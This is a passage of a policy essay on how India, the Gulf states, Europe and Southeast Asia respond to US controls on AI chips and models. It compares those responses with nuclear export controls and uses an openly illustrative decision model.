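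The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent.

Raja Mohan takes a much more favourable view. He considers India's entry a turning point, and says Trump is in effect upgrading India from the middle tier where Biden had put it. American companies are investing on that assumption, and Google alone plans to spend $15 billion on an AI centre in Visakhapatnam. But Washington dropped the tiers for every country nine months before India joined Pax Silica, so India did not gain its present freedom to import chips by signing.

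Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, welcomed the declaration but warned that the details were missing. Three months before the June directive, Bhandari urged Washington to assure partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted. Bhandari also predicted that India would keep hedging against dependence on the United States. In Bhandari's view, India might shut Chinese companies out of its AI supply chain, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment, but it would do so for its own reasons.

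An agreement that starts out vague can still succeed. Like the Pax Silica texts, the joint statement of July 2005 was not legally binding, and India waited more than three years for the waiver. But the 2005 statement named the laws and international rules that Washington would try to change, so India could measure progress against them. The Pax Silica texts don't name any American licensing rule that would change or give a date by which India could expect an answer.

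## How other middle powers have responded

India kept its weapons programme intact through three decades of nuclear controls and then obtained an exemption. Other countries that faced nuclear controls in the 1970s had different outcomes.

### South Korea, Brazil, Argentina and Pakistan

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. It arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant. Washington warned that the plant would endanger American loans for South Korean power reactors and the wider security relationship. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and cancelled the plant early the next year. Some of its scientists later carried out small unreported experiments, which the government disclosed in 2004, but the country never built a bomb. It built a large reactor industry and in 2009 won a contract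 for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

Brazil and Argentina rejected the NPT in much the same terms as India. The Brazilian diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro accused the treaty's sponsors of "freezing" world power. When suppliers demanded stricter safeguards in the 1970s, both countries secretly developed uranium enrichment at home. Argentina announced its success in 1983 and Brazil in 1987.

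By then civilian presidents had replaced the generals, and the two countries began to show each other their nuclear plants. In 1991 they created a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, and they also agreed to IAEA inspections. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and both kept their enrichment technology. They had called the treaty discriminatory and accepted it only after building their own inspection system, in which they were equals.

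Pakistan started its nuclear weapons programme after losing a war to India in 1971. France backed out of selling it a reprocessing plant in 1978, and Pakistan obtained much of what it needed covertly, through intermediaries abroad and with Chinese help. The United States cut off aid in 1979, restored it to get Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

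| Country | Protection from an ally | Main rival | Suppliers' leverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | American troops and a defence treaty | North Korea, then without a bomb | High | Gave up the programme |
| Brazil and Argentina | Distant | Each other, with no recent war | Moderate | Mutual inspection, then the NPT |
| Pakistan | Unreliable | India, which tested in 1974 | High, but Washington often chose not to use it | Built the bomb |
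| India | No nuclear guarantee | China, which tested in 1964 | Low | Built the bomb, later exempted |

A threatening rival and the lack of a dependable ally seem to explain which countries persisted, while dependence on the supplier explains how quickly pressure worked. Taiwan also fits this pattern, since it relied on the United States for its defence and twice gave up weapons work under American pressure. Domestic capability does not explain the outcomes, because Brazil had a much larger industrial base than Pakistan and stopped short of a nuclear weapon. These are a handful of cases, and the factors tend to occur together, so nobody can separate their effects with much confidence.

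### What larger samples add

Political scientists have looked for firmer evidence in data on all countries. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) looks only at sensitive help, such as enrichment plants and weapon designs, and finds that its recipients were more likely to acquire weapons. Both results suggest that denying help can limit proliferation. However, a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek foreign help, which may explain some of the correlation. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so there are very few cases to study.

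Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) is the most useful of these studies for judging India. Miller argues that sanctions look ineffective because researchers study only the sanctions that were imposed, after the threat had already failed. Suppose ten countries consider a weapons programme, and eight drop the idea because they depend on American trade and protection. The other two go ahead, suffer sanctions and carry on. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will find two failures and no successes, although the threat stopped eight programmes. Miller's analysis of countries between 1950 and 2000 supports this account for the period after the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible. On this view, India is like the two countries that went ahead, so we can learn little from its history about how countries like the other eight respond.

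Political interference, rather than export controls, may explain why late starters struggled. Jacques Hymans calculated in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that successful nuclear weapons projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about 17. Export controls tightened over the same period, but Hymans mostly blames politicians who interfered with their scientists. Ramana makes a similar complaint about India's reactors.

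Most middle powers today are more like South Korea in 1975 than India in 1974. They depend on the United States for chips and models, and many also depend on it for defence.

### The Gulf states' chip agreements

The UAE and Saudi Arabia went furthest in accepting American terms. They had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) argued that the UAE would welcome even the Diffusion Rule's caps because the rule at least offered a clear route to approval.

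The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, which helped it win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. The UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years when the two countries announced a partnership in May 2025 that included a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. It took until November 2025 for the Commerce Department to authorise G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

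By Harithas's conversion, 35,000 GB300s have about as much computing power as 130,000 H100s. Each company was therefore cleared for more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire middle-tier country without special approvals. This is the best result any middle power has obtained by accommodation in AI, but few others have that much capital and cheap energy to offer.

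It also covered only hardware, and Emirati users lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*) that trusted partners should help set such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### Exemption requests from Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union asked for exemptions from the June directive. As of 22 June, reports indicated that Washington would not restore British access. American and European officials had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but the Americans had made no commitment, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026).

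Neither got an exemption before the government lifted the controls for everyone eight days later. Lobbying by allies may have helped, but the order had also locked Anthropic's own foreign engineers out of the company's best models. While the controls were still in force, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) predicted for that reason that they would not last.

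The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos on 1 July, according to Axios, and hoped to get it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing its strongest cybersecurity models with selected organisations. AI Frontiers had written in June that the EU obtained access about two months after the first American users, which appears to conflict with Axios's account. The Commission's spokesperson said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". A week earlier the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, so they accepted an American framework while Washington was withholding the access they most wanted.

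The short-term damage to Europe was probably small. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public services.

### Calls for sovereignty and the money behind them

Politicians reacted much more strongly than the damage warranted. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the withdrawal to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Budgets changed less than the rhetoric did. Most of the statements below come from Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, the British sums from Chandler, and the account of Japan's Noetra project from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

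| Country | Statement in June 2026 | Money or decisions |
|---|---|---|
| France | President Macron championed joint French and Indian work on AI | Began replacing the American data company Palantir with a French supplier |
| Canada | Prime Minister Carney said it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" | C$2 billion for domestic compute, announced in 2024 |
| Netherlands | A Dutch member of the European Parliament warned of "digital colonization" | €13.5 million for a Dutch language model, announced in 2023 |
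| Britain | A former armed forces minister called for British frontier tools | £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026, and a £1.1 billion hardware plan in June |
| Japan | The developer Sakana AI advertised a model free of export-control risk | Noetra, a project on AI for robots and industry, with 44 investors |

Only the French decision on Palantir was clearly a response to the June directive, and it concerned data analysis software, which is far easier to replace than a frontier model. Canada and the Netherlands had committed their money years before. The EU proposed a law on public purchasing of cloud and AI services on 3 June, nine days before the directive, and the law was still a proposal in September.

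European spending on AI data centres fell short of earlier plans. In February 2025 the EU said it aimed to put €20 billion into "gigafactories", its name for very large AI computing sites. The tender that opened on 30 July 2026 offered up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies were expected to invest in 2026.

Much of the money spent on sovereignty also goes to American suppliers. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The Center for a New American Security, cited by Joshi, found that Nvidia supplied the processors for 52 percent of the sovereign AI infrastructure projects it tracked. The head of Civo, a British cloud company, told Chandler that Britain spends 90 percent of its government cloud budget with large American firms. Civo competes with those firms, so the figure should be treated with some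 caution, but Britain's tax authority and defence ministry had signed large contracts with Amazon and Google.

### Open models in Rio de Janeiro, Singapore and the UAE

Some governments have moved quickly to adopt open-weight models. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June directive and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think also build on Qwen. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the June releases as responses to American policy and says their timing was not a coincidence.

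The timing may well have been deliberate, but the models were not developed in response to the directive, because two days is too short to train and test a model. Singapore and the UAE had both turned to Qwen in 2025, probably because of its low cost and good quality, and the directive gave them another reason to keep using it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to many different models, and its customers are developers who switch between them easily. A ministry or a bank with a contract for one American model would not appear in this data, so overall dependence on American models is probably greater than it is among OpenRouter's customers.

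A country can combine these responses. The UAE runs American chips under American security conditions and builds a national model on Chinese model weights.

### Southeast Asia, Brazil and the November 2026 licence rule

The four Southeast Asian governments named in the November rule replied within days, and none of them refused to cooperate.

Singapore offered the most cooperation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore could help the United States check how companies there use chips. He also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against firms that used it to evade them. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there and most went straight to other countries. Wong thought Singapore could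 manage the loss of that trade and worried more about whether local companies could get the chips they need. The two governments agreed to work on "trusted access" for Singaporean users.

Singapore was on the list despite its earlier cooperation. Its police and customs began investigating Megaspeed, a local data centre company, in February 2025 and let BIS inspect the company that June.

Malaysia accepted the rule but complained about how it would work. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that officials planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington formally explained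 its requirements. On 1 December Johari asked the United States for importers' names, saying that Malaysia lacked proper records of who bought the chips and could not enforce the controls without them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but no limits on Chinese or other companies that want to invest in Malaysia and produce chips for their own markets. He admitted that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The condition he described does not appear in Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule, which concerns chips going into Malaysia,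 so he may have been referring to separate trade talks.

Indonesia stressed reassurance. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) lists three measures: a common position across ministries, stronger enforcement against misuse, and talks with Washington. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, told data centres to know who their customers are and what they compute. *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says* (Juwita, 2026) reports that in July, before the rule, a deputy minister spoke more bluntly about countries that use technology chokepoints as weapons.

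Thailand played down the effect of the controls. Its investment board expected none because the main digital investors in the country are American, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). Bangkokbiznews also reports that the commerce ministry said only 0.7 percent of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States, though the ministry sought talks on exemptions. That figure understates Thailand's exposure, because American rules also cover Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The investment board's reasoning shows how Washington, by exempting American-owned data centres, gave host governments a reason not to object on behalf of local ones.

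Brazil, the fifth country on the list, has the largest data centre plans in Latin America. Harithas describes a proposal by Scala Data Centers for a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" that would cost more than $90 billion.

The immediate disruption went beyond what the rule required. In late November Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping AI servers to all four Southeast Asian countries, although BIS had promised to consider licences case by case. It was unclear how long the halt would last. According to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026), Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said on 1 December that he looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and others on secure exports, but only for trusted partners.

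### Prospects for a middle-power bloc

Harithas predicted in February 2025 that the Diffusion Rule's middle-tier countries might work together on a "Third Way", pooling computing power across borders, designing simpler chips for particular industrial tasks and relying on open models. They would not match the United States, but they could need its permission less often. Harithas expected the American system to hold only while complying cost less than switching, alternatives stayed inefficient and China's own AI technology developed slowly.

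No such bloc appeared, but the prediction was never fairly tested. Harithas thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule, but the administration dropped it three months later, and the middle tier lost its common grievance. The November rule covers far fewer countries, which makes a coalition against it harder to assemble.

Under a more specific proposal that Brookings made in September 2026, Europe, Japan and South Korea would each commit a fixed share of government purchasing in areas such as power grids, hospitals and telecommunications, and would open these contracts to one another's suppliers. Companies could borrow against the guaranteed orders, as Airbus once did, and would gain operating data that improves their products. EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year, and 1 percent of that would be twice the public money in the gigafactory tender.

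The plan suits robots and industrial systems better than general-purpose models, where the American lead is largest. Brookings estimates that the full plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible public instruments could provide only tens of billions. International trade rules restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers, so governments would have to rely on security exceptions. The first joint project would be Noetra, which uses processors from Nvidia, an American company.

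According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can achieve much of what they attempt. He notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and argues that it would find the Act politically hard to enforce against American developers. He also argues that no international agreement can bind the United States while it considers control of its own AI development a strategic necessity. In his view, pursuing sovereignty leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery", where they suffer AI's disruption and get few of its profits. He thinks they should concentrate on governing how people use AI within their borders.

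Schwab and colleagues tested part of this by mapping the rules of 20 middle-power jurisdictions. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the 20 imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. These findings support Leicht's view of what middle powers have done so far, though they do not show what middle powers could do if they acted together. Leicht's criticism of sovereignty applies fully to the Brookings plan, but his criticism of regulation does not, because the plan relies on customers rather than rules.

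AI Frontiers offers a more hopeful view because American developers also depend on other countries. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, memory and chips that the United States cannot quickly replace. This dependence gives those four countries leverage, but Indonesia and Brazil have very little. The countries with the most leverage also rely on American troops or arms for protection, as South Korea did in 1975.

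These states also compete with one another. Australia stood to gain the data centres that the Diffusion Rule would have driven out of Malaysia. EU members argue over which of them will host the computers and whose companies will lead, and Japan and South Korea do not trust each other with technology. The Brookings plan would exclude Chinese equipment from critical systems, but Malaysia wants to keep its Chinese customers.

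Washington can exploit this by making separate offers, and it may try to discourage rival groupings directly. Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter that described Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of American allies. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

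Southeast Asia's leaders were at a regional summit in Manila in the week of the November rule. Anwar raised Malaysia's position with President Trump there, while Singapore's digital minister discussed access for Singaporean users with the head of BIS. Each government sought terms for its own companies.

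## When each response pays, and how AI differs from nuclear technology

The UAE, Singapore and Malaysia chose to keep American supply and accept at least some of its terms. Whether that was wise depends on how likely a cut-off is, how much damage it would do and how good a substitute the country could make. A small calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, shows how these factors trade off.

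### A decision model with invented numbers

Suppose a country has three options. It can rely on foreign AI and accept the supplier's terms. It can hedge by using foreign AI while paying for a weaker domestic substitute in case supply stops. Or it can build alone and use only the substitute.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Yearly value of foreign access | 100 |
| *q* | Chance of a cut-off in any year | Varies |
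| *L* | Disruption from a cut-off if the country is unprepared | 40 |
| *H* | Disruption if it is prepared | 10 |
| *d* | Share of *V* that the substitute delivers | 0.6 |
| *C* | Yearly cost of the substitute | 3 |
| *s* | Yearly political cost of the supplier's terms | Left open |

The average yearly result of each option is then:

- Rely: (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* − *s*
- Hedge: (1 − *q*)*V* + *qdV* − *qH* − *s* − *C*
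- Build alone: *dV* − *C*

A country that relies on foreign supply gets *V* in a normal year. In a cut-off year it gets nothing and suffers the full disruption. A hedging country pays *C* every year, but in a cut-off year it can use the substitute and suffers less disruption. A country that builds alone can't lose foreign supply and doesn't have to accept foreign terms, but it has to make do with the substitute every year.

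Hedging works like insurance. The substitute costs 3 a year, and in a cut-off it provides service worth 60 and reduces losses from disruption by 30. Hedging is therefore better than relying when *q*, the annual chance of a cut-off, is more than *C*/(*dV* + *L* − *H*) = 3/90, or about 3.3 percent. The country should pay for the substitute if it expects a cut-off more than once in thirty years.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Rely | Hedge | Build alone | Building alone is best if *s* exceeds |
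|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.6 − *s* | 96.5 − *s* | 57 | 41.6 |
| 5% | 93 − *s* | 94.5 − *s* | 57 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 72 − *s* | 87 − *s* | 57 | 30 |

With a 5 percent chance of a cut-off, hedging is slightly better than relying. Building alone is best only if the supplier's terms reduce the country's benefit by more than 37.5, over a third of what foreign AI is worth to it. If the terms did no harm, building alone would be best only if cut-offs happened in more than four years out of five. This is because a hedging country already has the substitute. Building alone would free it from the supplier's terms and the remaining disruption of a cut-off, but it would lose the better foreign product in every normal year. A country that fears a cut-off therefore has reason to hedge, but not to build alone unless the supplier's terms are very burdensome.

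A weaker or more expensive substitute makes hedging less attractive. If *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold rises from 3.3 to 5 percent. If *d* stays at 0.6 but *C* is 10, the threshold rises to about 11 percent.

The threshold also depends on how long the cut-off lasts. The formulas use one year, but the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. If a country lost only 18 days of service but suffered the same disruption, the threshold would be about 9 percent.

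Nobody knows the value of *q* for AI, and one episode is too few to estimate it. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that June 2026 may have been an aberration, but they expect the United States to use the power again. They cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. An executive order in June 2026 also created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. A government would need a lot of confidence in Washington to put the yearly risk below 3 percent.

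India's nuclear choices make sense in these terms. *s* was very large because the government wanted to keep a weapons programme, which would have been very hard to combine with full-scope safeguards. *V* was small, since nuclear power supplies only about 3 percent of India's electricity even now. India therefore refused the American terms and bought fuel from suppliers that asked for less. So far, the United States has asked for much less over AI, mostly security checks, reporting and distance from Chinese technology.

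### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas assume that the substitute already works. A country starting from nothing would pay *C* for years before it had any protection, and India's cryogenic engine took twenty years. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a supplier's power over a bottleneck depends on customers' stocks, switching costs and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as on market share. The formulas leave out stocks, although a country with two years of spare chips is safer than one with none.

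The table also leaves out prestige. A government may value a national model even if few people use it, which would make building alone more attractive than the table shows.

The most serious omission is that *q* and *s* stay the same whatever the country does. In reality, a good substitute gives a country bargaining power, and the supplier may offer milder terms to keep it as a customer. The supplier may also retaliate against a customer that is preparing to leave. Its terms can also rule out hedging, as the 1963 agreement did by tying Tarapur to American fuel. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) maps some of these reactions in a qualitative model, in which shortages of capacity lead a country to invest more while competing with other countries and drawing on their models and skilled workers. This model is more realistic, but it has no numbers, so it cannot give a threshold.

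In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) also argue against isolation, using a formal model. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. In their model, a government chooses a level of openness, *O*, from 0 (complete isolation) to 1 (full participation in foreign research, models and cloud services). The benefits of openness, *g* ln(1 + *kO*), grow more slowly as *O* rises, while its risks, *pO*, grow at a constant rate. The government gives sovereignty a weight of *α* and risk a weight of *λ*. It should open up until further openness would add as much risk as benefit, at *O* = (1 − *α*)*g*/(*λp*) − 1/*k*. A government that worries more about risk should be less open, but should cut itself off only if *λp* is large compared with the benefits.

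This result depends partly on the assumed benefit and cost curves, because benefits that grow more slowly and costs that rise steadily tend to produce an answer between the extremes. The model also treats exposure as a constant loss, so it cannot distinguish a gradual loss of access from an overnight one.

Their treatment of the substitute is more useful. Control over models depends on the product of data and compute, so money spent on one achieves little if the other lags. A country could therefore raise *C* a great deal by buying GPUs and see little change in *d*. They find that India has footholds in data and compute but weaker control over models, and they recommend investing in data and compute together.

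### How AI differs from nuclear technology

The largest difference is in *V*. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in nearly every sector. In the formulas, doubling *V* to 200 lowers the hedging threshold from 3.3 to 2 percent and, at a 5 percent risk, raises the threshold for building alone from 37.5 to 75.5. As AI becomes more valuable, a country has more reason to prepare for a cut-off, but it should also accept harsher terms before giving up foreign supply. Supplier states can therefore ask for more in return for AI than they could for reactors.

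Cut-offs are also faster with AI. American fuel deliveries to Tarapur slowed for years before they stopped, and the station kept running at reduced output until French fuel arrived. In June 2026, businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their work stopped mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Customers who used the models through other companies' cloud platforms lost access at the same moment. Their contingency plans covered a supplier's technical failure, but not a legal order that the supplier could not fix. *Chips, Code, and Control* (Abhivardhan and Panda, 2026), a brief published three days after the directive, warned that foreign platforms could cripple a country's digital economy without any physical embargo. A short interruption would do less harm than that, but *L* is probably large compared with *V* for services that people need every hour.

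A substitute for AI also loses value faster than one for nuclear technology. Tarapur's reactors started up in 1969 and were still taking fresh fuel fifty years later. An old bomb holds its value even better because, Horowitz and Kahn argue, even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They contrast this with AI, whose usefulness depends on performance. By 2026 a developer could spend under ten million dollars to match a model that had cost several times that to train in 2023, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but by then competitors and attackers had better ones. If a country builds a substitute worth 60 percent of foreign AI and then stops improving it, *d* may drop to 0.3 within a few years. To hold *d* steady, the country has to keep buying chips and retraining, which raises *C*.

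How fast *d* falls depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski note that even in cybersecurity, much routine work, such as sorting through system logs or deciding which software to patch first, does not need a frontier model.

AI and nuclear technology differ most sharply in how easily they can be copied. Bomb designs have been fairly easy to learn about, but a bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which is very hard to produce. Model weights, by contrast, are the finished product. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, accept that publishing weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation, since it lets anyone with moderate skill skip the expensive training. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that further training can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. This is a serious problem for supplier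 states, but ease of copying is also the main reason a middle power can hedge cheaply.

The suppliers also differ. India bought its nuclear fuel from a government agency, the US Atomic Energy Commission, whereas AI customers buy from companies. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A customer therefore faces risk from both Washington, which can forbid the sale, and the company, which can raise its prices, favour other customers or go out of business. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading developers financially fragile because they spend far more than they earn and depend on investors' confidence. If each source carried an independent 5 percent risk, the combined risk would be nearly 10 percent. Companies have an incentive to resist cut-offs because a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad, but the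 government's order in June overrode that incentive.

Finally, governments have not agreed where to draw the line between safe and dangerous AI. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb. Klyman and Piliero find no equivalent in AI, because the same system that helps a chemist design a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent. But they overstate how clear the line is for nuclear technology. They describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses used fuel for its power stations, and India made its first bomb with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

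The usual proxy for a danger threshold in AI is 10²⁶ training operations, which measures the computation used to train a model rather than how dangerous the model is. If training methods keep improving at their recent pace, a developer could match a model trained at that threshold three years later with about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. Anthropic and the government also had no agreed standard in June 2026, when they disputed whether a particular jailbreak was dangerous. A country buying access cannot tell in advance which capability will trigger the next order, so *q* is harder to judge than it was for uranium.

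### Whether chips are like enriched uranium

The comparison with nuclear weapons has become part of the political argument over chip sales. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). In April Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called such comparisons madness. "We are not enriched uranium," he said, according to Digital Today, and he argued that China could develop chips on its own. Both men had a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wanted to sell chips to them.

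Sastry and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, give the most careful version of the comparison. Miners dig up uranium ore, and plants turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake and then enrich it, a little for power stations or a lot for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models of varying capability. Each process is slow, costly and possible to monitor. Strictly speaking, a chip is more like a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, than like enriched uranium itself, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. The centrifuge comparison fits India's position better because a chip, like a centrifuge, keeps working after the seller stops selling, whereas a reactor burns its fuel and needs more.

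The supply of chips is also more concentrated. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, according to Sastry and colleagues, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that chips, like nuclear material, are costly, countable and made by few suppliers. But it warns that chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect, and that the nuclear system took decades to build.

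Horowitz and Kahn reject even this limited comparison because, they argue, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can plutonium. Smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. In their view, export controls gain some time but also give customers a reason to look for substitutes. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) takes a position between the two camps. It compares AI's possible consequences to those of nuclear technology, but suggests that traditional treaties may be too slow for something that spreads so easily.

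For middle powers, Sastry and colleagues are more accurate about hardware. Horowitz and Kahn's evidence is mainly about China, which has a huge chip industry. They also make nuclear technology sound easier to control than it was. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan all learned to enrich uranium despite the suppliers' efforts, and none of them can make an advanced AI chip. Horowitz and Kahn are more convincing about models, where a good open-weight alternative may be enough for most businesses and many armed forces. The two sides also agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility that controlling compute can only delay others from getting a capability, not stop them.

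Some researchers want to copy nuclear institutions directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would restrict outsiders' access to the best chips. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and found that the comparison can be useful even without copying the institutions. It gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss and shows them what has failed before.

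One of those warnings comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A study that Hatz cites concludes that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead, which is close to what India said about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz sorts the 43 works under four headings: the early history of the technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these headings covers how countries respond when others refuse them the technology, though the review mentions the criticism that a club of advanced states would deepen global inequality.

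### Which of India's lessons apply to AI

The lesson India learned from Tarapur still holds for AI. A country should trust what it possesses, in this case installed chips and downloaded weights, more than what a supplier has promised. Satellite navigation suggests that other countries share India's worry about relying on suppliers. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Most of the European countries involved were American allies, and they kept using GPS while building their own system as a hedge.

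Officials had to keep revising supercomputer controls as ordinary technology caught up, and they will have to do the same with AI rules like the 10²⁶ threshold. The way India got its exemption also carries over to AI. Washington made an exception for India because it needed the country against China, and the Gulf states have won chips in much the same way with their capital and energy.

India's success in building its own technology is a weaker guide for AI. A small, dated Indian reactor could still produce electricity, but a dated AI model falls further behind foreign competitors' models every year. India also built its supercomputers from foreign processors that anyone could buy, but the AI chip rules now cover the processors themselves.

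Finding another supplier will probably also be harder for AI than it was for nuclear fuel. When the United States stopped fuelling Tarapur, India could turn to France and later Russia. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. India's alternatives to American models would therefore come mostly from China, its main rival. A Brazilian government might be less reluctant to rely on China.

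Holding out for better terms is much riskier with AI than it was with nuclear technology, because AI keeps improving. India waited 34 years between its first nuclear test and the suppliers' exemption, and the delay partly helped it. Its engineers kept what they had learned, its bombs did not become obsolete, and suppliers slowly lost hope of changing its policy. A country that refused American terms for AI and waited even ten years would probably fall further behind each year, while its companies competed with foreign ones that had the best models.

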